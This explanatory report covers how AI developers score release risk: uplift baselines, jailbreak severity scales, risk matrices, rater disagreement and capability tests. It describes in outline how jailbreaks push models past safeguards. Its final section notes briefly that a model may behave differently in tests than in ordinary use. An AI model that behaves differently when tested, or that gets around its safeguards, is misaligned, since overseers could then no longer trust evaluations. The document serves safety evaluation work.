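# Risk scores for AI release decisions: missed dangers, false alarms and uncertain severity

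## What a release risk score is and how it can be wrong

The release decision is the choice of whether to make a new AI model available, to whom, and in what form. A risk score is a number or a band, such as "low" or "high", that combines judgements of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. If the score is above a certain level, called the line, the developer withholds the model, restricts it or strengthens its safeguards.

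Anthropic and OpenAI published the first company frameworks for release decisions in late 2023, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include both firms. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for federal officials to vet the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before public release, with developers taking part voluntarily, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

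### The choices open to a developer

The widest form of release is open weights. The developer publishes the model's weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone can then download them, run the model on their own machines and alter it, and nobody can recall the weights. Alternatively, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a website or through an API, which connects their own programs to it. The developer can then filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts.

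A staged release starts with a small or vetted group and expands as evidence comes in. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved, O'Brien reported, and Anthropic, which had taken Mythos 5 offline under a government directive, restored it for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Three months later, Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the general public for the time being, AFP reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

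The remaining option is to delay release, which is less safe than it looks because the company's own staff may keep using the model. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* says that an Anthropic spokesperson made roughly this point to the news site Axios. The spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, but that the company may hold back releases even when that is costly.

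The same model can carry different risks depending on how it is released. Under its December 2026 policy, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for its downloadable models, assesses downloadable weights separately from its website and API, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Approval for the website and API does not cover the download, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains. DeepSeek also plans to switch off its online service's protections when testing models for download, because anyone with the files could run them without those protections.

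### Likelihood, severity, baseline, uplift and safeguards

Likelihood is the probability that somebody attempts the misuse and succeeds within a stated period, such as the chance that a burglar gets into a house this year. The period matters because a steady chance of 1% a year is nearly 10% over ten years. Severity is how much harm would follow if the misuse succeeded. For a burglary, that ranges from the loss of a bicycle to the loss of everything in the house. The scale for AI goes much higher. The Frontier Model Forum cites the UK's National Risk Register, where "catastrophic" means tens of billions of pounds of damage or more than 1,000 deaths.

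The baseline is what the burglar already has, such as a crowbar, and uplift is what something new adds. An electronic lock pick that opens the door in fifty seconds gives little uplift to a burglar whose crowbar does it in a minute, but a great deal to one who had no way in. For an AI model, the baseline is the tools and knowledge available without it, such as search engines, textbooks and older models. Safeguards, such as the house's alarm, are meant to keep a capability from causing harm. A model's safeguards may include training to refuse certain requests, filters on its inputs and outputs, and checks on who may use it.

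Uplift changes when the baseline does, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its safeguards. Suppose an attacker uses a jailbreak to make a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been rated severe at the time, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the attacker gains nothing and the rating drops to zero.

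Reviewers have to choose between a fixed baseline and a moving one. A fixed baseline keeps ratings consistent over the years, but a developer that keeps to it may fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards, and the threat changes anyway for reasons unrelated to AI. A moving baseline is open to what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". If ten releases in a row each raised an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the previous release, a rule that stops only increases of 25% or more would allow all ten, and the attacker's chance would end at about 2.6 times its starting value.

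Companies used different baselines at the time of the Forum's June 2025 survey. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compared a new model with what was already available. DeepSeek's later policy also uses a moving baseline. It allows the release of a model that is weaker, in a given area of risk, than the strongest existing open-weight model.

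### Scores, grids and thresholds

Frameworks turn these judgements into a decision using numerical scores, likelihood-by-severity grids or capability thresholds. For a numerical score, reviewers rate the model on several questions, combine the ratings and compare the total with the line. Anthropic's draft works this way, but it rates jailbreaks rather than whole models. Reviewers score each jailbreak on four factors, including how much an attacker gains and how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, and the sum determines a level from 0 to 4.

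In a likelihood-by-severity grid, reviewers judge likelihood and severity separately. They choose a row for likelihood ("rare", "possible", "expected") and a column for severity ("minor", "serious", "catastrophic"), and the cell where the two meet gives the rating. A rare catastrophe and an expected serious harm may both be rated "high". The release decision can then follow a rule based on the rating. In a sample framework from METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewers compare the risk assessment results with a set of risk tiers and judge whether the safeguards are effective enough for the measured risk level.

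With a capability threshold, reviewers test whether the model can do a specified dangerous thing, rather than estimating likelihood or severity at the time of the decision. If it can, the developer must add safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve company policies, lists these thresholds as the first component. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes a recent case. OpenAI had concluded that its model Astra, with suitable tools and access, needed no step-by-step human direction to discover flaws that nobody knew about in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks. This made Astra the company's first model to reach the level it calls Critical, which requires stronger safeguards.

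A model that crosses a capability threshold may still be released. Developers usually then ask whether it is acceptable to deploy with its safeguards in place.

Capability thresholds are popular partly because they are convenient. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that a limit on risk itself is more principled. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. But estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to apply such a limit directly, so the paper recommends that a company first state how much risk it accepts, then work out at which capability a model would exceed that amount, and set the capability threshold there.

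Few companies seem to have properly defined how much risk they would tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria, and every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. The grades cover only published documents, and a company's actual practice may be better or worse. If a threshold is set too high, a company can test a model correctly, find that it falls below the threshold, and still release something dangerous.

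### Wrong scores and wrong decisions

A false negative is a model that reviewers rate below the risk threshold even though releasing it would cause the harm the threshold is meant to prevent. A false positive is a model that they rate above the threshold even though releasing it would not cause that harm. Underestimating or overestimating a score leads to one of these errors only if it puts the model on the wrong side of the threshold, so a small error in the score may reverse the decision while a large one may leave it unchanged.

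Precision in a risk estimate matters most near a limit, as British nuclear regulation illustrates. Koessler and colleagues report that regulators there treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. If a plant's true risk is one in 100 million and assessors estimate one in two million, they are wrong by a factor of fifty, but they still correctly class the plant as broadly acceptable. If the true risk is 11 in 100,000 and they estimate 9 in 100,000, they are off by less than a fifth, yet they wrongly place the plant below the unacceptable range.

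Moving the line reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Anthropic deliberately widened what it calls the safety margin for the filters on its model Claude Fable 5, so that they block more harmless requests and let fewer harmful ones through. These filters sort single requests rather than whole models. How far to move the line depends on how bad each kind of error is.

A bad decision also differs from a bad outcome. A drunk driver who gets home safely still made a bad decision. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that somebody acquires a biological weapon with a model's help. About one in 10,000 such releases should lead to that harm. That one case would not prove that the company had misjudged the odds or was wrong to accept them, just as a year without harm after an untested release would not prove that the release was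 sensible. Whether a model is a false negative depends on what its release would cause, but the decision should be judged by what the reviewers knew and could reasonably have found out.

### A worked example with 100 models

Suppose that 100 models are reviewed and 10 of them are dangerous, meaning that their release would cause the harm in question. The reviewers don't know which 10. They flag 20 models as above the line, and 8 of those are dangerous. They have therefore missed 2 dangerous models, raised 12 false alarms, and correctly left 78 safe models unflagged.

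| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Cleared | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The reviewers flagged 8 of the 10 dangerous models, or 80%, and cleared the other 2, which are the false negatives. They flagged 20 models in total, of which 8, or 40%, were dangerous and 12 were false positives. People easily confuse these two percentages, and a developer could advertise the 80% while a critic complained about the 40%, with both figures being accurate.

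The overall share of correct decisions is a worse guide than either. The reviewers judged 86 of the 100 models correctly, flagging 8 and clearing 78. If they had cleared all 100, they would have been right about 90 but released all 10 dangerous models.

The 40% also depends on the base rate, the share of models that are dangerous to begin with, which the reviewers don't control. If dangerous models become rarer, the figure falls below 40%, even if the reviewers still catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 12 in every 90 harmless ones, about 13%.

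| Dangerous models per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False positives | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 120 | 40% |
| 40 | 32 | 8 | 128 | 20% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 132 | 5.7% |

Suppose *d* is the share of models that are dangerous, *c* is the share of dangerous models that reviewers catch, and *f* is the share of harmless models that they wrongly flag. The share of flags that are right is then *cd* / (*cd* + *f*(1 − *d*)). When *d* is very small, even a modest *f* produces many more wrong flags than right ones. A long run of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that the reviewers are careless, because it may only mean that dangerous models are rare.

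### Why a novel capability is the hard case

We could calculate the tables because we knew the truth about every model in the example. Real reviewers have to estimate *d*, *c* and *f*, and the natural way is to count past cases. But a novel capability is one that no earlier released model had, so there is no record of its misuse to count. Reviewers who flag a model with such a capability can't tell whether two in five flags are right, as in the top row of the second table, or about one in eighteen, as in the bottom row.

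Nuclear engineers often take their probabilities from the historical failure rates of components, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, whereas estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and the numbers that do exist often come from asking experts. Stelling and colleagues add that traditional high-risk industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents. Relying on that approach is unwise when the first accident could be irreversible or global in scale.

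Severity is also uncertain, because nobody has seen what happens when an attacker with the new ability succeeds. Safeguards are hard to judge because no real attacker has yet tried to get around them to use the new ability.

A model may also have a dangerous capability that nobody thought to look for. Most of the twelve companies in the review by Stelling and colleagues scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, and their frameworks tended to cover only predefined categories such as biological weapons and cyberattack. If a model's danger lies outside those categories, reviewers may clear it even if they judged every risk on their list correctly.

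## Choosing the scales and combining the scores

After listing the risks, reviewers must decide which scales to rate them on, how many steps each scale has, and how to combine several ratings into one. Any of these choices can move a model across the release threshold, even if reviewers have judged every fact about it correctly.

Anthropic published its own choices in July 2026 in a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, released when it restored Claude Fable 5 after a suspension. Reviewers who score whole models face the same problems.

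### How Anthropic's scale works

Reviewers first score capability gain, the scale's term for uplift, which is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the scanners, public exploit tools and other resources the attacker already has. The top score of 4 goes to a jailbreak that produces expert-level output, or makes experts much faster, with severe consequences if somebody misuses it. If a jailbroken model proposes twenty attacks and only two work, the attacker needs expertise to pick out the two, so the score is lower. If the capability gain is zero, the reviewers stop and record CJS-0, or "informational".

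Otherwise they score three more axes. Breadth is the number of targets, tasks or attack types the technique works on, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill is needed to turn knowledge of the technique into an attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the top score, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0. IT Brief New Zealand describes a middle level for techniques that testers acting as attackers could find with ordinary effort.

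The reviewers then add the four scores, and the total puts the jailbreak in one of five levels, from None (0) to Critical (4). Anthropic wants the levels to be exponential, with each several times more serious than the one below, but doesn't specify the multiple. If the multiple were five, a Critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a Low one.

Averages of such levels can mislead. Suppose a developer finds four jailbreaks at level 2 one year, then one at level 4 and three at level 0 the next. The average level has halved, from 2 to 1. But if a level 1 jailbreak counts as one unit of seriousness and each higher level counts five times as much as the one below it, the total has risen from 20 units to 125.

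The level given by the sum is a minimum. Reviewers may raise it if they think the scale underestimates the real risk, but they may not lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising a level include a single very dangerous output, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with others. This rule accepts more false positives in exchange for fewer false negatives. However, a reviewer who finds the level too high can easily get around the rule by going back and taking a point off one of the axes.

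### What a moving baseline does to the rating

Because Anthropic's baseline moves, a jailbreak that makes a model find the Log4Shell flaw would have been rated severe in 2021 but gets CJS-0 today. *Log4shell*, a symposium paper, reports that the flaw itself scores 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard score for software flaws. That score doesn't fall with time. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) explains that the main CVSS score covers only the qualities of a flaw that stay constant, and that users who want to account for changes, such as the arrival of a patch, have to add an optional score. The two scores are compatible because Log4Shell is still as dangerous as ever to an unpatched computer, but a jailbreak that finds it no longer gives an attacker anything new.

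Because scoring stops at zero, a mistake about the baseline matters more than a mistake on any other axis. If reviewers wrongly believe that a free tool can already do what the jailbroken model does, they will give the jailbreak the lowest rating even if it is public, works on every kind of target and takes no skill to use. Reviewers should therefore run the existing tools on the same task rather than assume the tools can do it.

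They also have to decide whose existing abilities to use as the baseline. Anthropic's first axis measures whether a jailbreak helps people who are already experts in cyberattack, "and not only novices". A jailbreak that turned thousands of beginners into mediocre attackers but didn't help experts could get a low score for capability gain. That may be reasonable if experts cause most of the damage, but it could produce a false negative if the main worry is that many more people could attempt an attack.

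### The Frontier Model Forum's draft

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic co-founded, has since drafted a similar scale for use across companies, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Tom's Hardware). Reviewers score each of four components from 0 to 3. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
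|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Attack capabilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs steering by a highly knowledgeable person | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
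| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The sum of the two parts gives the final rating, which ranges from low to critical. The Forum considers capability gain the most important component and uses it as both a floor and a ceiling for the others. A jailbreak that offers nothing new therefore can't get a high rating just because it is easy to find.

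The Forum's baseline also changes over time. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model flood a website with traffic until it goes offline. Criminals already sell that service, so the jailbreak adds little unless it enables a better attack than those on sale. A score of zero is therefore unlikely to mean the same thing in 2026 and 2028. A zero means only that a company should deal with the jailbreak through its usual policies and ordinary security ratings, and the jailbreak may still be harmful.

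The Forum's likelihood score measures how easy a jailbreak is to find and use. The probability of misuse also depends on how many people want to carry out the attack, how often they try and over what period, and the draft's components cover none of these. Two jailbreaks could be equally easy to find and use, yet one might attract thousands of fraudsters and the other nobody. Leaving these factors out is a sensible simplification for a company deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it means the score can't be read as a probability.

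### Scoring biological tools

RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have scored AI tools built for biology, such as those that design proteins or predict how viruses mutate. For their *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), they defined eight categories of tool, found 1,131 tools from 76 countries, and narrowed these to 57. They assessed each of the 57 for capabilities that somebody could misuse, maturity and availability, and gave it a composite score.

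RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools red, for high concern, and 15 amber, for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the red tools are open source, according to Zakaria, so nobody can recall them.

The 57 scored tools aren't a representative sample, because the team was looking for the most advanced ones. The 23% figure therefore doesn't estimate the share of all biological AI tools that are dangerous. Dividing 13 by 1,131 to get about 1% doesn't give that share either, because nobody scored the other 1,074. Careful scoring of the finalists also can't identify a dangerous tool that the search or the shortlisting missed.

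Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't disclose which finalist tools the team scored. This makes the ratings hard for outsiders to check, because another team can't easily score the same 57 tools and compare results. The obvious argument for withholding the names is that a list of red tools would also help somebody planning an attack.

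RAND is building an observatory that will update the assessments continuously and share the details only with trusted government users. It also plans a calculator that will estimate a tool's risk from the characteristics and deployment choices that developers enter. RAND says the calculator won't serve as a safety certificate. That caution seems right, since a developer who wants a lower score can try different answers.

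A separate RAND tool from 2026 has only two axes, according to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly. The first rates how severe a biological modification could be, across five functions of viruses, such as which hosts they can infect. The second rates how much technical skill an actor would need, including the uplift that AI gives to less skilled people. Help for novices is central to RAND's rating, whereas Anthropic's first axis gives it little weight. RAND proposes the tool as a basis for regulatory red lines and conditions on federal funding, so its scores could have legal consequences.

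### Why adding and multiplying ranks goes wrong

Most of the numbers in these systems are ordinal, meaning that they show order but not the distance between steps. Places in a race are also ordinal. The winner may finish a hundredth of a second ahead of the runner-up, who may finish a minute ahead of the third, so we can learn little about anyone's time by adding up places.

Suppose reviewers rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ratings. The first risk, a 30% chance of $1 million in harm, gets a 4 for likelihood and a 2 for severity. The second, a 3% chance of $100 million in harm, gets a 2 and a 4. The second risk's expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the harm, is $3 million, ten times the first's $0.3 million. But both risks score 8, so any cutoff the reviewers choose will treat them the same.

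Adding the levels doesn't help, because both risks then score 6. The steps on the two scales differ in size. Going from level 2 to level 4 multiplies the likelihood by ten, from 3% to 30%, but the severity by a hundred. If reviewers instead count each likelihood step as half a point and each severity step as a full point, the first risk scores 4 and the second scores 5. Each additional point then means ten times the expected loss.

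More generally, let *L* be the likelihood level and *S* the severity level. If each likelihood step multiplies the probability by *a*, and each severity step multiplies the harm by *b*, the expected loss is proportional to *a*^*L* × *b*^*S*. Its logarithm is *L* log *a* + *S* log *b*, plus a constant. Adding the levels with weights log *a* and log *b* therefore ranks the risks correctly. The product *L* × *S* generally doesn't, even if the scales have equal steps. In the next table, every step on both scales is a factor of ten.

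| Likelihood level | Severity level | Product | Sum | Relative expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The first three risks have the same expected loss, but multiplication ranks the middle one far above the others. Worse, it ranks the rare catastrophe in the third row below the modest risk in the last, although the catastrophe has ten times the expected loss. A developer that multiplies ranks and sets its line at 6 would flag the modest risk and release the model that could cause the catastrophe. (If a few extreme cases account for most of the harm, even the expected loss is hard to estimate.)

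Anthropic adds its scores, which is easier to defend than multiplying them. The sum would have a clear meaning if each point on each axis stood for the same multiple of risk. Anthropic describes the resulting levels as exponential, but it doesn't say that the points on the axes are. Moving one point from confidential towards public probably doesn't increase the danger by exactly as much as moving one point up in capability gain.

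### Wide bands and risk matrices

A likelihood-by-severity grid, or risk matrix, avoids arithmetic, but sorting risks into bands creates other errors. Suppose "possible" means a probability of 1% to 10%, "expected" means anything higher, and "serious" means harm of $10 million to $100 million. A 9% chance of $90 million in harm is "possible" and "serious", with an expected loss of $8.1 million. An 11% chance of $11 million in harm is "expected" and "serious", so it gets the higher rating, although its expected loss is only $1.2 million.

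The top band is usually the widest, because it has no upper limit. On the British scale mentioned earlier, any event that kills more than 1,000 people counts as catastrophic, so an attack that killed 2,000 people and one that killed 2 million would be in the same column. Once a model is in that column, reviewers can't use the grid to record that a new version's worst case is a thousand times worse.

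The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox analysed these faults mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He concluded that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. He also found that a matrix can be worse than choosing at random if likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that likelier risks tend to be milder.

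A two-by-two grid is enough to show how a risk matrix can do worse than chance. Suppose likelihood and severity are both measured from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as low. A risk that is low on both gets a low rating, and a risk that is high on only one gets a medium rating. If the two numbers always add up to 0.75, a risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 gets a low rating, and its expected loss (likelihood times severity) is 0.14. A risk with a likelihood of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 gets a medium rating, but its expected loss is only 0.065. Every risk rated low has a larger expected loss than every risk rated medium, so guessing at random which of two such risks is larger would be more accurate than using their ratings.

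AI misuse may well show the correlation that Cox warned about, with frequent small frauds at one end and very rare mass-casualty attacks at the other. Real risks won't line up as neatly as those in the example, so a matrix will rarely fail as completely.

To repair the matrix, E. S. Levine proposed logarithmic axes in *Improving Risk Matrices* (2012). Each band on these axes covers the same multiple, such as 0.1% to 1%, then 1% to 10%. The diagonals of the grid then correspond roughly to equal expected loss, which removes some of the reversals. If each band spans a factor of ten, the expected losses of two risks in the same cell can still differ by a factor of nearly 100. Reviewers must also state what "possible" means as a percentage, and they may have no good way to do so for a novel capability. In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (2013), David Ball and John Watt found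 that assessors gave the same hazard very different ratings, even after long reflection.

### Double counting

A sum also counts a property twice if two of its parts measure it. Suppose reviewers score a model from 0 to 4 on each of four questions, two of which are "how much does it help beginners?" and "how little skill does an attacker need?". A model that is easy to use can get 8 of the 16 points for that one property. A model that only an expert can use, but that makes much worse attacks possible, may score lower just because ease of use is counted twice.

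Anthropic's draft tries to prevent this by defining the boundaries between its axes. Capability gain covers expertise in cyberattack, while ease of weaponization covers skill at using language models. Reviewers score ease of weaponization as if the attacker already knew the technique, so the difficulty of obtaining it counts only under discoverability. The axes probably still overlap somewhat. Anthropic notes that a broad technique is more likely to cover every step of an attack, and completing more steps would also take an attacker further beyond existing tools. The draft gives no data on how often scores on the axes rise and fall together, but reviewers could check by scoring a few dozen past jailbreaks.

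### How far trained raters agree

A well-designed formula is of limited use if two reviewers enter different numbers for the same case. CVSS is a good source of evidence because security staff have used versions of it for many years. Raters choose a value for each of eight metrics, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network. A formula converts these values into a score from 0 to 10, which falls into a band from None to Critical. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, says that the score measures severity and that nobody should use it to measure risk.

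Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 people who use CVSS, with an average of 6.5 years' experience. Each rated four security problems from a set of eight. The researchers focused on three metrics that experienced users had described as difficult and took the correct answers from FIRST's worked examples.

For a flaw in Google Chrome, about 70% of participants gave the official answer on where the attack comes from. Another type of flaw lets malicious code on a web page run whenever somebody visits, and participants were more divided on whether this attack needs any action by the victim. The official guidance counts visiting the page as an action, but only 58% of participants did. The researchers' measure of agreement for that question was 0.02, where 1 would be complete agreement.

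The hardest metric was scope, which records whether a flaw in one component affects resources beyond that component's security boundary. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Participants split roughly 60 to 40 on each of the five flaws for which the researchers examined scope.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same problems again, mixed with two new ones. Of these participants, 68% put a problem they had rated before in a different severity band.

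| Problem rated twice | Same band | Lower band | Higher band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code stored on a web page | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server reveals its software version | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Flaw in Adobe Acrobat | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing protection for browser cookies | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 67 | 24 | 27 |

The 68% is a share of people, each of whom had two chances to change a rating. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 (43%) changed, 24 down and 27 up. The participants therefore hadn't generally become stricter or more lenient, and the changes look more like noise.

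Earlier experiments also found inconsistent severity ratings. Wunder and colleagues report that in a 2015 study by Holm and Afridi, with 384 participants, 38% of ratings fell in a different severity band from the one in the US government's vulnerability database. In a 2020 experiment by Allodi and colleagues, security experts and security students were more accurate than computer science students, but their scores still varied widely.

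These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement in everyday use. Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose metrics that people argue about, and their participants worked alone from short descriptions, although 55% said that colleagues always or often review their scores at work. But the participants were rating common types of flaw using a mature system with official examples, and reviewers of a novel capability have none of those advantages.

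More experience didn't improve accuracy in the 2023 study, although Allodi and colleagues had found that it did. Participants who consulted the official documents while rating were more accurate, and so were those who correctly answered questions about them. But about 30% had never read the documents. On one question about what the "availability" metric covers, 57% chose the same wrong answer and 38% chose the right one. Personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation in accuracy, so the researchers mainly blamed unclear metrics and scattered guidance. If they are right, rewriting a vague scale should improve accuracy more than looking for better raters.

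Some participants also worked backward from the score they wanted. One admitted to arbitrarily choosing "physical" as the attack vector to force a low score. That participant may well have been right that the problem was minor, but anyone scoring a release can do the same when a launch date is near.

Such disagreement could change a release decision. Suppose a reviewer scores a model on four axes, adds the scores and flags the model if the total reaches a threshold. On each axis the reviewer is right 60% of the time, one point too low 20% of the time and one point too high 20% of the time, with independent errors. If the true total is exactly at the threshold, there is a 34% chance that the reviewer wrongly clears the model. If the true total is two points above the threshold, the chance is only 2%. Rater noise therefore matters mostly for close cases, and a developer could ask for a second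 scoring whenever a total is within a point or two of the threshold. A second scoring wouldn't help if all the reviewers shared the same mistake, as most participants did on the availability question.

Anthropic's draft includes no experiment of this kind, though one would be cheap to run. A few dozen reviewers could independently score the same twenty jailbreaks, then score some of them again months later.

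### What scores still do well

Even so, 80% of the participants in the CVSS study found the system useful, although 85% found it inconsistent. Their comments suggest that they valued different parts of it. One wrote, "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring."

Scores are good at rough ranking. The biological index helps its users decide which tools to examine in more depth, and they can do that without knowing which tool is the seventh most dangerous and which is the eighth. If the team wrongly rates a harmless tool amber, the result is a follow-up assessment that finds nothing. Wrongly rating a dangerous tool green is more serious, because the tool may then go unexamined for some time, so it makes sense to reassess a few of the lower-rated tools as well.

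They also give people a shared vocabulary. Anthropic says it wrote its draft because developers and governments have no agreed way to tell each other how serious a jailbreak is. "CJS-3" won't mean exactly the same thing to everyone, but it is more informative than "concerning", and two people who disagree can start from the definitions behind it.

Scores also leave a record, if reviewers keep more than the total. CVSS users record their answer on every metric in a short coded line next to the final score, so a second rater who gets a different result can see which answer caused the difference. For an AI model, the record should also include the date, the existing tools that reviewers compared it with, and the reasons for any discretionary increase. Without the date and the list of tools, someone reading a 2026 rating of zero in 2028 can't tell whether the model was weak or the other tools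 were already just as good.

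## Testing what the model can do

Reviewers rely mainly on tests to score capability gain or decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. These tests include written questions, simulated attacks, and experiments in which people try to do something difficult with the model's help. They show only what happened under test conditions, so reviewers still have to judge what a real attacker could do with the model.

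### From a test result to a score

Developers usually publish their results in a system card, a document that describes a new model and its safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows how test results led to one coding model's rating. The company studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It chose a test for each skill and set a pass mark for each. A model that passes all three tests may get a cyber rating of High, which requires stronger safeguards.

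Each test leaves out something that real attackers face. In the capture-the-flag test, the model breaks into a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the test's designers have planned the route. CVE-Bench covers only flaws in web applications. Cyber Range is a simulated network with less clutter than a real one and no defenders who might notice the attack. A model could pass all three tests and still fail against a well-defended company, so OpenAI considers passing them necessary but not sufficient for High capability.

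Requiring three passes also makes it easier to miss a dangerous model. Suppose such a model has a 90% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent. It would pass all three 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time, so reviewers who relied on the tests alone would miss it 27% of the time. The miss rate would probably be lower in practice, because a model that does well on one cyber test is likely to do well on the others. OpenAI also considers other evidence.

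| Kind of test | Why it may underestimate the danger | Why it may overestimate the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | Poor prompts, refusals, missing tools, or a score already at the maximum | Knowing an answer is easier than doing the work, and the training data may have included the questions |
| Simulated tasks | Too few attempts, or missing tools | No defenders, and a tidy environment |
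| Trials with people | Participants may use the model badly, and newer models may appear before the results do | Organisers supply equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain |

### How tests miss a dangerous capability

Capability elicitation is the effort to draw out the most a model can do during a test. If testers do it badly, they measure their own prompting as much as the model. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the grading criteria. But one-sentence hints showed that the agents had the necessary knowledge. A reviewer who saw only the 41% would underestimate what the same models could do for somebody who knew which hint to give. (That person may already be an expert, so reviewers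 also need to decide which users they are worried about.)

Refusals can hide a capability too. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.2-Thinking refused 30% of the questions or gave deliberately safe answers, which made it look weaker than similar models. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts such responses as successes, because an attacker might get past the refusals. This can overstate the model's ability. Suppose a model would get 60% right if it answered every question, but it refuses 30% of them at random. It scores 42% if testers count refusals as failures and 72% if they count them as successes.

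A test result also depends on how many attempts the model gets. For its capture-the-flag test, OpenAI estimates how often a model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. A model that solves a puzzle on 10% of attempts has a 1 − 0.9¹² = 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12. The 72% figure is more relevant when an attacker can practise in private, because they can keep trying. An attacker whose failures set off alarms needs the first attempt to work, which is roughly why OpenAI scores CVE-Bench by single attempts.

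Testers may also withhold tools that a real user would have. OpenAI ran one of its laboratory-protocol tests without web browsing so that the model couldn't look up the answers, but an attacker would let it browse. Other tools don't exist yet when the developer runs its tests. One of the researchers behind a large biology trial points out that outsiders may take months to build software that makes a new model more useful (METR, 2026).

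A test can also become too easy. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known security flaws into working attacks. A perfect score shows only the minimum the model can do, because a model capable of much harder tasks would get the same score. OpenAI was also concerned that the training data might have included the answers (contamination), which would make the score too high. It built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently.

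Biology tests have become less useful for a similar reason. Companies could once cite scores below those of human experts as evidence that a model was safe. By early 2025, METR notes, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A score that high can't rule out danger, but it also doesn't show how much a beginner could achieve with the model.

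A model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges this limitation for its alignment tests.

### When knowledge isn't the main obstacle

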